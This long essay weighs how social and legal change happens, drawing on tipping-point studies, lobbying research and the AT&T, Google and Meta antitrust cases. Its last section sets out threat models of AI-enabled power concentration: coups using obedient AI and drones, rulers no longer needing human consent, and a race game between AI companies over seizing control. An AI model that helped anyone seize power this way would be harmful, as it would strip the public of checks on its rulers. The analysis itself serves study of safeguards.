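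The economists told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure. Every man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a service that would help her find a job. Of the men who were told the figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of those who were not. With about 250 men in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17 percentage points.

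The effect lasted beyond the session. Three to five months later, about 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other wives. More of them had also been to an interview, but the increase in employment was too small to distinguish from chance.

This is good evidence for one step in preference falsification, that people act differently when they learn that others secretly agree with them. The economists didn't test whether the change spread, with each wife who found a job making the next husband more willing to let his wife work. Their success also depended on conditions that a campaign against a powerful company can't count on. The men agreed with each other, each could act without anyone else's permission, the Saudi government was trying to get more women into work, and no one had a reason to spend money on keeping the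 men misinformed.

### Same-sex marriage in the United States

Campaigners often cite same-sex marriage as proof that a society can tip. The law certainly changed quickly. In the spring of 2011, same-sex couples could marry in five states, and four years later they could marry in 37. In June 2015 the Supreme Court extended the right to the whole country. Public opinion moved much more evenly, as Gallup's polls show:

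| Year | Support for same-sex marriage | Average rise since the previous row | States allowing it that spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% | | 0 |
| 2004 | 42% | 1.9 points a year | 1 |
| 2011 | 53% | 1.6 points a year | 5 |
| 2015 | 60% | 1.8 points a year | 37 |

Generational replacement, in which older opponents die and younger supporters reach adulthood, probably explains only part of the rise in support for same-sex marriage. If 1.5 per cent of adults were replaced each year, and 70 per cent of the newcomers supported same-sex marriage compared with 25 per cent of those who died, support would rise by about 0.7 points a year, less than half the actual rate. The sociologist Dawn Baunach analysed surveys from 1988 to 2010 and found that most of the change came from people changing their minds.

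Feedback may explain why they did. In a 2013 survey by the Pew Research Center, 28 per cent of supporters said they had once held a different view, and the reason they gave most often was knowing someone gay. As acceptance grows, more gay people can safely come out, so more of their relatives and colleagues know someone gay, and acceptance grows further. If this loop had been the main cause, support would probably have sped up at some point, and in these polls it didn't. The polls don't rule this out, though, because the middle of an S-shaped curve looks much like a straight line.

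Court rulings can't explain most of the rise in support for same-sex marriage, since support had already reached 60 per cent before the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed people before and after the decision and found that it changed their sense of what other Americans thought, but not their own views.

Court rulings explain much of the speed of the legal change. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal law that had refused to recognise same-sex marriages, and lower courts then used its reasoning to overturn one state ban after another. In 2015 the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide by five votes to four. Persuasion and generational replacement had slowly built majority support, which a few judges then turned into law. The sudden change therefore came from crossing a legal threshold, and there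 is little evidence that a committed quarter of the population tipped the rest.

Early legal success also provoked a backlash. After the highest court in Massachusetts ruled in favour of same-sex marriage in 2003, voters in 13 other states added bans to their constitutions in a single year. Support has also fallen among some groups. Gallup found that Republican support dropped from 55 per cent in 2022 to 41 per cent in 2025, though national support stayed close to 70 per cent.

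### Fast change and tipping

The change looks like a tipping point if we count only states between 2011 and 2015, but opinion from 1996 onwards follows a nearly straight line. Manjana Milkoreit, whose earlier definition of a tipping point requires feedback, has since argued that researchers overuse the label, and Eker and colleagues make the same criticism. Applying the term to any rapid change makes tipping points look more common than they are.

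*Automated Detection and Structuring of Social Tipping Point Evidence* (Perera, Abaeiani and colleagues, 2026) summarises several attempts to raise the standard of evidence. Milkoreit found that most work on social tipping is conceptual, because measuring it takes substantial resources. Riekhof and colleagues showed that whether a tipping point appears can depend on the period a researcher examines. Hodbod and colleagues' rules for case studies require evidence of the feedback mechanism as well as of fast change. To meet that standard for same-sex marriage, a researcher would have to show that rising support led more people to come out, and that this in turn raised support by a measurable amount.

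The paper by Perera and colleagues, which appeared in September 2026, also shows how far the field is from applying these rules. They built a system of language models that searches climate documents for evidence of social tipping points. It rates each passage on five criteria:

- felt social consequences
- shared awareness
- a shared understanding of causes and effects
- demand for changes in habits
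- demand for political action

None of the five criteria covers feedback, sudden change or reversibility, and a passage can qualify with a "weak" rating on just one of them. An article about residents' anger over a flood could therefore qualify without describing any tipping.

The part of the system that finds the passages is not yet reliable either. On a benchmark of 161 passages, it classified 71.4 per cent correctly. But 117 of those passages contained no evidence of tipping, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 72.7 per cent. It got 87.5 per cent right on the 72 clearest passages. During training, the model confused passages that discuss tipping points in theory with passages that document real ones. The developers added examples to correct this, but dropped them because they made the model too conservative. Even the paper's summary of the literature describes Centola's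 online naming-game experiment as field evidence.

Researchers choose to write about same-sex marriage or the fall of the Berlin Wall because the change happened. Better software wouldn't correct this bias. To learn whether a large minority or a burst of publicity makes change more likely, researchers would also have to study causes that had these advantages and failed.

### When the target has something to lose

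Gun control is one such cause. In April 2013, about 90 per cent of Americans told pollsters they favoured background checks on more gun sales, but a bill to require them failed in the Senate with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Opponents of same-sex marriage were well organised too, but few of them stood to lose money or power by losing, whereas gun manufacturers did and had allies who could punish a senator at the next election. A company that expects a new law to cost it billions is in much the same position as the gun manufacturers.

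The 3.5 per cent rule gives little guidance about such a company. Chenoweth cautions that it may not apply to movements with goals other than those in the data: removing governments, ending occupations or winning independence. A firm also doesn't need public consent the way a ruler does. It can ignore a march by 12 million people as long as its staff keep working, its customers keep paying and the government leaves it alone.

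The lesson that transfers best is to focus on the people a target depends on. Chenoweth argues that uprisings succeed by persuading soldiers, officials and business owners to stop cooperating. In South Africa, strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions led many white business owners to speak up for the anti-apartheid movement. According to Harvard Magazine, Chenoweth's recent research with Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking found that well-chosen pressure on such people can start a cascade of defections even when very few people take part. For an AI company, the equivalents would be its engineers, large customers, investors and chip suppliers. The approach works only while the company needs them, and automation could reduce its need for engineers.

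Campaigns against companies' projects also provide some evidence. Eker and colleagues cite a study of 649 protest movements against fossil fuel and low-carbon energy developments. Protesters managed to stop, suspend or slow some of the projects, which shows that wealthy opponents don't always win. But activists were assassinated in 10 per cent of the cases.

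## The case for slow work on law and institutions

A movement that stops one pipeline has to start again when the company proposes another, unless a law bans such pipelines. Many people who study politics think that societies usually limit power through laws like this. Somebody drafts a workable rule years before it can pass, a coalition keeps pressing for it, and once it passes, an agency enforces it against companies that resist. On this view, campaigners can prepare for change even though they can't choose when it comes.

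Monbiot expects an idea to win once about a quarter of the population accepts it. People who favour institutional work expect a reform to stall for long periods, even when most voters want it, and then to become law suddenly when an event makes the old arrangement hard to defend.

### Waiting for an opening

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of these openings in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. In the late 1970s he held 247 interviews with people working on American health and transport policy, asking which subjects were getting attention and why. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop mostly independently. People notice problems through accidents, statistics and complaints. Specialists write and revise proposals, often with no crisis in mind. Politics changes with elections and the public mood.

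A *policy window* opens when a new problem or a political change gives a proposal a chance of passing. Somebody then has to present an existing proposal as the answer to whatever is worrying people in power. Some windows are predictable, such as when a law comes up for renewal in Congress. Others follow a crash, a scandal or a landslide election. Most close quickly, because attention moves on or the people in office change.

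Suppose that a window for a reform has a 10 per cent chance of opening each year and stays open for six months, and that writing a workable bill and finding sponsors takes two years. These figures are invented. A group that starts when the window opens will always be too late. A group with a bill ready has a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one window in ten years. If it wins at a quarter of windows, it has a 22 per cent chance of winning within the decade, so nearly four out of five groups that did this work well would not have won the reform after ten years.

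Policy windows are much easier to identify afterwards than beforehand. If a bill passes, an analyst can say that the window was open, and if it fails, that the window was shut or that nobody used it. Kingdon's account explains why preparation could help, but showing that it does would require identifying windows in advance and comparing how prepared and unprepared campaigns fared.

In 1993, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones named the resulting pattern *punctuated equilibrium*, a term they borrowed from evolutionary biology, meaning long stability broken by short bursts of change. In Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*, Baumgartner described it as "no change, no change and no change — and then some huge reform". He and Jones argue that Congress can attend to only a few subjects at once and leaves the rest to specialists, most of whom are comfortable with existing policy. A problem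 has to become serious before it displaces the others. Once legislators have gone to the trouble of reopening a law, they have little reason to stop at a small adjustment.

As with same-sex marriage, the law can change in a burst without a sudden shift in public opinion.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

Historians of reform tend to study reforms that happened. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, avoided this by sampling the issues lobbyists were working on, whether or not they came to a vote. They drew organisations from the reports that American lobbyists must file, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the issue he or she had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from normal trade relations with China to the fees that clinical social workers could charge in nursing homes. The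 researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 issues | 58 issues |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

When policy did change, it usually changed a lot, as punctuated equilibrium theory predicts. The work was also slow. On 62 of the 98 issues, people had been lobbying before the study began and continued after its first two years. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, took the study as an argument for patience and suggested that a longer follow-up might have found change on more than half the issues. That is possible, but two measurements two years apart can't show where the trend would have levelled off.

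Policy changed on 41 per cent of the issues, but this doesn't mean that 41 per cent of campaigns succeeded. On 22 issues, several sides wanted different changes, so a new policy could be a defeat for some of them. The 41 per cent figure also doesn't show that lobbying caused the changes.

Money was a poor predictor of who would win. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52 per cent of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47 per cent. According to the synopsis of the published book, Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure.

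It helped much more to be defending a policy that already existed, or to have the president as an ally. The researchers estimated each side's chance of getting at least part of what it wanted within two years, holding other factors constant. "Poorer" and "richer" here refer to the 20th and 80th percentiles of a side's resources relative to its opponents':

| Side | Poorer than opponents | Richer than opponents | Administration not opposed | Administration opposed |
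|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking change | 17% | 32% | 24% | 6% |
| Defending existing policy | 76% | 94% | 88% | 29% |

A poor defender of existing policy therefore did far better than a rich challenger. The figures for the administration cover only 12 issues on which it actively opposed existing policy, and presidents may prefer fights they expect to win. Even so, the figures suggest that reformers who want to limit a company should care a great deal about who holds the White House.

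Money may matter more than these results suggest. Wealthy groups usually faced wealthy opponents, partly because each side's spending provoked the other's. If two sides always match each other's spending, the slightly richer one will win about half the time, but either would probably lose if it stopped spending. Only 19 issues had a large imbalance. Policy changed on five of the 12 where the side seeking change was much richer, about the same rate as in the whole sample, and on one of the seven where the side defending existing policy was much richer.

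Current policy also reflects past victories by the wealthy, who now defend it. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of American banks, which collected fees on student loans that the government guaranteed. To keep those fees, the banks only had to prevent change, and they kept doing so.

Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, adds that business can pursue many issues at once, while citizens' groups have to focus on the biggest ones. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that lobbying spending can cancel out overall even while a small top tier of interest groups influences which policies pass. A company could lose half its public fights and still do very well from issues that no one else had the staff to work on.

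Business sometimes lost when it faced organised opposition. It won nine of the 11 issues on which it opposed labour unions, but when it stood alone against citizens' groups allied with unions or professional associations, it won nine and lost seven. These numbers are small. Few of the issues threatened a company's existence or control of its market, so the results probably overstate the chances of success for a campaign that threatens either.

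### How long a narrow win lasts

A 20-year campaign for a law would be a poor use of time if the next legislature repealed the law. To study how often this happens, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 policies on which American states had held close referendums since 1900, and checked whether each was in force decades later.

He looked at close votes because they are close to an experiment. A proposal that gets 50.5 per cent of the vote has almost the same support as one that gets 49.5 per cent, and bad weather on polling day could have reversed the results. If proposals that narrowly passed are far more often in force 40 years later than those that narrowly failed, passing is probably the reason. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity design*.

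Freitas-Groff estimated that passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. This estimate accounts for defeated policies that passed later by another route. Suppose that, after 20 years, 80 of every 100 policies that narrowly passed are in force, and 35 of every 100 that narrowly failed are in force because somebody tried again. The original victories would have made the difference for 45 of those 80 policies.

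This greatly affects cost-effectiveness. If the gap stayed at 40 points for a century, winning a close vote would keep the policy in force for an average of 40 more years. An evaluator who assumed that winning only brought the policy forward by five years would underestimate the value of winning by a factor of eight.

He found similar persistence in acts of Congress, state legislation and referendums in other countries. But policies that affected more people, or got more news coverage before the vote, tended to persist less, and a limit on a powerful company is likely to affect many people and get a lot of coverage. A law can also stay in force after it has stopped mattering, because companies have found a way round it or the technology has changed. The estimate also covers only what a win is worth, not how much work it takes to get one.

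Decisions that don't go through a vote may be much easier to reverse. Baumgartner and colleagues describe a 1997 legal opinion from President Clinton's Interior Department that limited each mining claim to one site for processing ore. The industry tried to overturn it in Congress but won only an exemption for one mine. After George W. Bush took office, his appointees rescinded the limit.

### Breaking up the electricity pyramids

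The rest of the evidence comes from attempts to limit companies that controlled an important technology. The cases below are well documented because the attempts were large, and most of them produced a binding order. Campaigns that never got that far are missing, so the cases can show how limits work and how long they take, but not how often attempts succeed.

| Target | Official action began | Limit took effect | What changed hands | What was later undone |
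|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity holding companies | 1928 | 1935, with most break-ups in the 1940s | Local power companies | Congress repealed the act in 2005 |
| AT&T's patents | 1949 | 1956 | Free use of nearly 8,000 patents | The ban on entering other businesses ended in 1984 |
| AT&T's local telephone service | 1974 | 1984 | 22 local telephone companies | Mergers reunited much of the network by 2006 |
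| Google's search engine | 2020 | Partly in 2026 | Search data, once the terms are settled | Appeal pending |

In the 1920s, holding companies, which own shares in other companies, took control of more and more of the American electricity industry. By stacking these companies in a pyramid, a few people could control far more than they owned. Suppose an investor spends $1 million on half the shares of a $2 million company. That company spends its $2 million on half of a $4 million company, which does the same with an $8 million company, and so on. After four steps, the investor's $1 million controls $16 million of power stations. Real pyramids also used debt and non-voting shares to control more with the same money. By 1932, the eight largest holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the private electricity industry, and state regulators had no authority over owners in other states.

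In 1928 the Senate ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, to investigate. Four years later Samuel Insull's electricity empire collapsed and ruined many small investors. Franklin Roosevelt then won the presidency with a large majority in Congress. The case fits Kingdon's account well, since the collapse created a problem, the election provided the votes, and the FTC had already spent years gathering the evidence needed for a law.

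The companies still nearly defeated the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. They flooded Congress with telegrams, and a Senate committee found that many carried the names of people who had never agreed to send them. The clause requiring break-ups, which opponents called the "death sentence", survived in the Senate by one vote, but the House rejected it. The compromise generally restricted each holding company to a single connected system and banned the pyramids with the most layers of companies.

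Most of the big holding companies then refused to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforced the act, until the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1938. The court did not uphold the break-up clause until 1946, 18 years after the Senate ordered the inquiry. Holding companies sold their local utilities or gave the shares to their own investors, and the number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958.

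Congress loosened the act in 1978 and 1992 and repealed it in 2005, leaving federal regulators with powers to review mergers and inspect companies' books. The act had lasted seventy years even though many rich companies hated it. The chance to pass it in 1935 was brief, but it would have achieved little if the commission's staff had not spent the next two decades enforcing it.

### AT&T, twice

AT&T owned most of America's local telephone service, the long-distance network, the equipment maker Western Electric, and Bell Labs, where researchers had invented the transistor. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from the rest of the company. During the Korean War the Defense Department pressed for a delay, because Bell companies were working on missiles and nuclear weapons. A friendlier administration settled the case in 1956 and let AT&T keep Western Electric.

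AT&T had to stay out of businesses other than regulated communications, which kept it from selling computers. It also had to license all its existing patents for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of the free licences by matching Bell's patents with similar ones owned by other companies and comparing the amount of innovation that later built on each. Innovation based on Bell's patents rose and stayed higher.

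In their 2017 working paper, Watzinger and colleagues put the increase at 17 per cent and found that it came mainly from young and small companies. Cooper and Arnao (2026), in *Designing Europe’s Search Data Sharing Rules for Competition in the AI Era*, put it at 12 per cent. Either would be a good result for a settlement that many people at the time considered a surrender.

But the increase occurred only outside telecommunications. Bell still owned most of the local telephone companies, and they bought their equipment from Western Electric, so a rival with free access to the patents had few customers. The settlement promoted innovation by spreading Bell's technology through the rest of the economy, but it failed as a check on AT&T because it left the company's power over telephones almost untouched.

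The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. In 1976 AT&T got nearly 200 members of Congress to sponsor a bill that would have protected it from competition in long-distance calls, but the bill never passed. In 1981 the defense secretary urged the Justice Department to drop the suit. The head of the department's antitrust division refused, and in January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local companies, which became seven independent regional companies on January 1, 1984. In return, AT&T could enter the businesses the 1956 settlement had barred it from.

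AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to below 60 per cent ten years later. Then Congress rewrote telecommunications law in 1996, and the regional companies that had been split from AT&T began to merge. One of them, SBC, bought two of the others, then bought AT&T itself and took its name. It then bought a third, and by 2006 it owned four of the seven regional companies and their former parent.

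Mobile networks and cable companies now competed for the same customers, so the industry had not quite returned to where it started. AT&T had also voluntarily spun off Western Electric and Bell Labs in 1996, 47 years after the government first asked for a separation. The break-up lasted long enough for competitors to establish themselves, which may be the most that a limit on a company in a changing industry can do.

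On the day AT&T agreed to its break-up, the Justice Department dropped a case against the computer maker IBM that it had filed in 1969. That case had also lasted about as long as a reform campaign takes, and it ended without any order against the company.

### Google's search engine

The FTC began investigating Google's search business in 2011 and closed the inquiry in 2013 without suing. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, and in August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, largely by paying Apple and others to make it their default search engine.

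The government wanted Google to sell its web browser, Chrome, and possibly its Android operating system, but the judge ordered neither sale. According to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), Google may no longer sign exclusive contracts, but it may still pay Apple for a place on the iPhone. It must also give competitors some of its search data and supply them with search results.

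These remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but by late May Google had not been required to hand over any data, because nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies counted as competitors. *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 30 October the judge expressed concern that the preparations were still taking so long.

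Cooper and Arnao compare the order with the 1956 patent licences, but the order needs a supervisor for as long as it lasts. Patents are already public, so companies could start using Bell's inventions as soon as they had a free licence. Google has to strip personal details from its search data and deliver the data repeatedly, which it would prefer not to do. The European Commission is drafting a broader data-sharing rule under EU law, so Google might face a stronger limit in Europe even if it wins in the United States.

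Google has asked the appeals court to throw out the whole ruling, arguing that it won customers by having a better product. If that fails, it wants AI companies denied access to the data, since their products did not exist in the period the lawsuit covered. In November the technical committee that oversees the remedies told the judge that Google could feasibly supply search results to such companies, according to *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026).

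The states that joined the suit want a tougher order. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their argument that Google will otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". The court will hear the appeal in January 2027, more than six years after the government sued.

The case has at least survived two changes of president, while the limit on mining sites did not survive one. But the judges in both of Google's recent monopoly cases have declined to break the company up. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in September another judge, who had found that Google illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising technology market, also refused to order a sale. She instead imposed rules on Google's conduct and six years of monitoring.

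### The case against Meta

Meta, then called Facebook, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and regulators did not oppose either purchase at the time. The FTC sued in 2020 to undo both. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that Meta had no monopoly in social media, as Verdict's *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions* reports. After five years of litigation, Meta still owned both companies.

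The lawsuit may still have been worth bringing, since an agency that sued only when it was certain to win would leave many monopolies alone. But the loss does show that waiting can weaken a case, because the market kept changing while the lawyers prepared. *Meta Tells DC Circ. To Reject FTC Appeal* (Koenig, 2026) reports that Meta repeated on appeal in August its argument that competition from TikTok and YouTube leaves it with no monopoly. If Meta is right, competitors did some of what the FTC wanted a court to do, but if the FTC is right, Meta bought its two most dangerous rivals and kept them because the challenge came too late.

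The FTC argues that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, not when the case came to trial (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). The same appeals court will also hear this case in January (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). If it sides with the FTC, companies will have less to gain from delay. If it sides with Meta, an agency that sues a company in a fast-moving field such as AI may have to prove that the company still has a monopoly several years after the complaint.

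## The case that limits will fail or do harm

A lawsuit against Google or Meta works only if the company still has to obey the court when the ruling finally comes. Some people who worry about AI doubt that it will have to, because a company or ruler with good enough AI might be able to ignore or remove limits. Others fear that campaigns for limits will backfire, or think AI would be safer in fewer hands.

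### Rulers who need fewer people

Pessimists about limits start from automation. As AI systems replace workers, more of a country's income goes to the systems' owners and less to people who live on wages. AI systems may also take over AI research. The first developer to reach that point could use its systems to build successively better ones and leave its competitors behind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any intellectual work that people can. *AGI and World Government*, a note from the research group Forethought, raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI would effectively become a world government.

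Even without a runaway lead, AI could free rulers from having to win over the soldiers, officials and workers they have always needed. Longview Philanthropy calls this *coalition substitution*.

The historical research that von Knebel (2026) reviews in *Tearing at the Seams?* partly supports the idea. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when rulers needed large armies and higher taxes to pay for them. Industrial employers also came to depend on educated workers, who could bargain. The theory that rulers shared power because they feared an armed public has less support, since countries where many people own guns aren't noticeably more democratic. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) concludes more generally that states serve their people largely because they depend on them for labour, taxes and military service.

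That may be too strong. Britain and the United States stopped conscripting soldiers decades ago without taking away anyone's vote, so a right can outlive the need that led rulers to grant it. But both countries still needed their citizens to work and pay taxes, and AI could remove all of these needs at once. Oil states are a rough guide to what might follow, because governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less accountable to their citizens. A few AI companies that paid most of a country's taxes could have the same effect.

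*Selectorate theory*, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), makes the argument more precise. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the part whose support keeps the leader in office. A leader with a small winning coalition can buy its loyalty with private rewards, such as contracts and villas. If the coalition is large, each member's share of the same money is very small, so the leader does better to spend it on things everyone can use.

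As an invented example, suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend, and spending it on public services would be worth $200 to every citizen. If he needs 10 million supporters, he could pay them only $100 each, so he funds the services. If he needs only 10,000 officers and officials, he can pay them $100,000 each, and everyone else gets nothing. Direct payments are worth more to his supporters than the services once he needs fewer than five million of them. If AI cut that number to 100, each would get $10 million.

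The theory is better at predicting how such a leader would behave than at predicting that a democracy will end up with one. Election rules determine how many supporters a democratic leader needs, and automating the civil service doesn't change those rules. Someone would first have to make elections stop mattering. In the past that took many soldiers and officials, so replacing them with AI could remove an important safeguard.

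### Strikes, protests and machines that obey

Strikes would lose much of their force. If half of all workers walked out, output would fall by about half in an economy where people do all the work, but by only 2.5 per cent in one where AI systems do 95 per cent of it. Protests would also lose force, because the police in Belgrade ignored an order to fire, and a machine built to obey would not. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) adds that a ruler could later replace even the people who had helped him seize power.

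The arithmetic assumes that the remaining human jobs matter no more than the automated ones. A few hundred technicians who keep the data centres running could have more leverage than a million office workers, if nobody can replace them quickly. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, which makes the case about strikes, acknowledges that autonomous armies will still need maintenance and supply chains. Severini (2026) recounts in *War by Other Means* that a Ukrainian brigade captured Russian positions near Lyptsi in December 2024 with no Ukrainians on the battlefield. The soldiers piloting the machines could still have refused.

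*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Rulers rely on loyalty and sacrifice, which a machine can only simulate, and autonomous systems may act in ways the regime never approved. Automation also creates a growing number of redundant, angry citizens. The point about loyalty is plausible as long as developers can't fully control their systems, and 80,000 Hours also thinks that fear of losing control might deter people from using AI to seize power. The point about angry citizens is weaker, because people without work have no labour to withhold.

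### Who would enforce the limits

Many foreign-policy experts also doubt that governments will keep control. Between April and June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed its members and those of partner institutes about AI and world order in 2035. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses. Only 5 per cent of respondents expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep pace with AI. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* adds that 75 per cent expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over states. Respondents' top concerns included *regulatory capture*, in which an industry comes to control the officials meant to oversee it.

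That last finding is weaker than it sounds. CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked where institutions' failure to keep up was most likely to cause instability, and offered four answers plus "other". Three of those four became the top concerns, and the published results give no percentages for them.

The respondents disagreed about whether AI would be concentrated. Forty-six per cent expected only two or three actors to be able to build the most advanced systems in 2035, while 54 per cent expected dozens. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61 per cent expected concentration, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 65 or over, the largest age group. Fifty-four per cent thought mass protests against AI over jobs, energy costs or the environment would barely affect how concentrated AI became, but 44 per cent thought they would make international rules more coherent. The respondents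 were mostly North American, and CFR doesn't claim that they represent experts in general.

The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 specialists for *AI and the Future of National Security*, with support from the Future of Life Institute. The survey suggests how regulatory capture might happen. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the specialists worried that the American government depends on the AI industry for expertise, and the survey found that the government can't verify developers' claims. An agency with its own testers would be harder to capture.

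Even a well-run agency can't help if a powerful leader abolishes the rules it enforces. Forethought accepts that leaders could remove many safeguards but thinks safeguards would still lower the risk substantially. Some, such as the terms on which a company supplies AI to a government, can't be changed without more than one party's consent. Others protect powerful people from each other, which gives those people a reason to defend the safeguards. And many leaders might seize power only if it were easy, in which case even a safeguard that a determined leader could dismantle would stop them.

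Automation removes people who could refuse an order, and the measures that best withstand the pessimists' argument replace that check. Developers could train AI systems to reject illegal orders. An army could divide its autonomous weapons among many officers, buy them from several suppliers and fit them with off-switches that don't depend on the AI. The hard part is deciding what the systems should do in a constitutional crisis, when two authorities each claim the law is on their side. These measures also have to be in place before the machines are deployed, while soldiers and engineers can still refuse to work unless the measures are adopted.

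The pessimists' case would be stronger if one developer's lead kept growing after AI took over most of its research, or if strikes at heavily automated employers began to fail. It would be weaker if competitors kept catching up within months, or if armies still needed human consent at many points.

### Campaigns that help the wrong people

Campaigners could also increase the danger they are trying to reduce. 80,000 Hours warns that drawing attention to extreme concentration could mobilise those who stand to gain from it, give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble for power. Nobody has measured any of these effects.

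Some of the research itself might give people ideas. Forethought's report on coups includes a story in which a chief executive orders his robots to build an army of tiny drones and takes over the country. Someone who runs such a company probably wouldn't need the suggestion, but 80,000 Hours considers detailed accounts like this easier to misuse than work on audits or transparency. It also recommends talking about "power concentration" instead of "power grabs", though its own profile uses both.

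A scramble is more worrying because it could happen even if nobody wanted power for its own sake. Suppose, with invented values, that two AI companies would each get 10 if neither seized control. A company that moves first to seize it gets 6, and one that holds back while its rival moves gets nothing. If a company thinks the chance that its rival will move is *p*, holding back is worth 10 × (1 − *p*), so it is better only while *p* is below 40 per cent. A campaign that raised both companies' estimates of *p* from 30 to 50 per cent would start the race the campaigners feared. Inspections that let each company check on the other would lower those estimates and make a race less likely.

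Limits can also move power to someone who is harder to check. A law that gives officials control over AI companies makes it harder for a chief executive to seize power but may make it easier for a president, who also commands the police and the army. Longview Philanthropy sees this risk even in technical safeguards, because tools for checking whether a company has secretly trained a model to serve one person could also help a state control how companies train their models. In the CFR survey, more than 60 per cent of respondents thought that nationalising a leading AI company would concentrate AI further, and 43 per cent thought the same of a binding international treaty.

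The best reply is that oversight doesn't have to put one person in charge. Forethought wants AI developers to report to legislators from all the major parties, to independent auditors and to several parts of government. It also wants contracts that give both the company and the government a veto over dangerous projects. Protecting whistleblowers is safer than these measures because it lets more people raise the alarm without giving anyone new power to command.

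The case against government oversight would be stronger if there were evidence that officials had used AI safety powers to punish critics or to keep the best models for themselves, and weaker if courts and opposition legislators regularly stopped such attempts. Until there is evidence either way, anyone estimating the value of a limit has to subtract something for the risk of such abuse.

### Fewer developers and fewer dangers

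People who favour some concentration of power mostly fear it less than other dangers from AI. A developer without competitors would have less reason to skip safety tests to release a model first. Dangerous capabilities would also be easier to keep from spreading. Suppose each developer of a dangerous model has an independent 1 per cent chance of letting someone cause a catastrophe with it. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3 per cent with three developers and about 40 per cent with 50.

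One critic of the 80,000 Hours profile argues that some central enforcement is unavoidable. If AI makes it easy to design weapons that nobody can defend against, somebody has to stop the most capable models from spreading, because nobody can recall a model once it is public. In the critic's view, other precautions would not be enough. Defenders would need to protect against every possible weapon. Deterrence works among a few nuclear powers but would fail among thousands of groups, some of which want destruction. Controlling raw materials might require inspecting every laboratory on Earth, and an authority able to do that might as well control the AI. The enforcer would also need AI at least as good as that of the groups it polices.

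This is a serious argument, but it doesn't support leaving the enforcer unchecked. The critic wants to widen political control over a small number of AI systems, for example by letting Congress vote on their priorities. Forethought also wants courts, legislators and perhaps allied countries to oversee any central project. Both could accept a central project under strong democratic control, though they disagree about whether one is needed. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* calls the overall effect of centralising very unclear. A single project would end racing between Western developers, but China might speed up in response, and competition can push companies towards better safety. The paper tentatively concludes that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power.

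Some proposals aim to get the benefits of a monopoly while limiting the monopolist. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* favours a joint project that would be the only developer of AGI and would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. A narrower plan would give one project a monopoly on the largest training runs and leave private companies to compete over products.

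Controlling access to each capability separately may avoid much of the conflict. If only one group has a dangerous capability, it could use it to seize power, and if everyone has it, a terrorist could use it too. Forethought therefore suggests different rules for different capabilities:

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Few people, with several government bodies watching |
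| Hacking | First the people who protect critical systems |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Planning and strategy | The public, in most cases |

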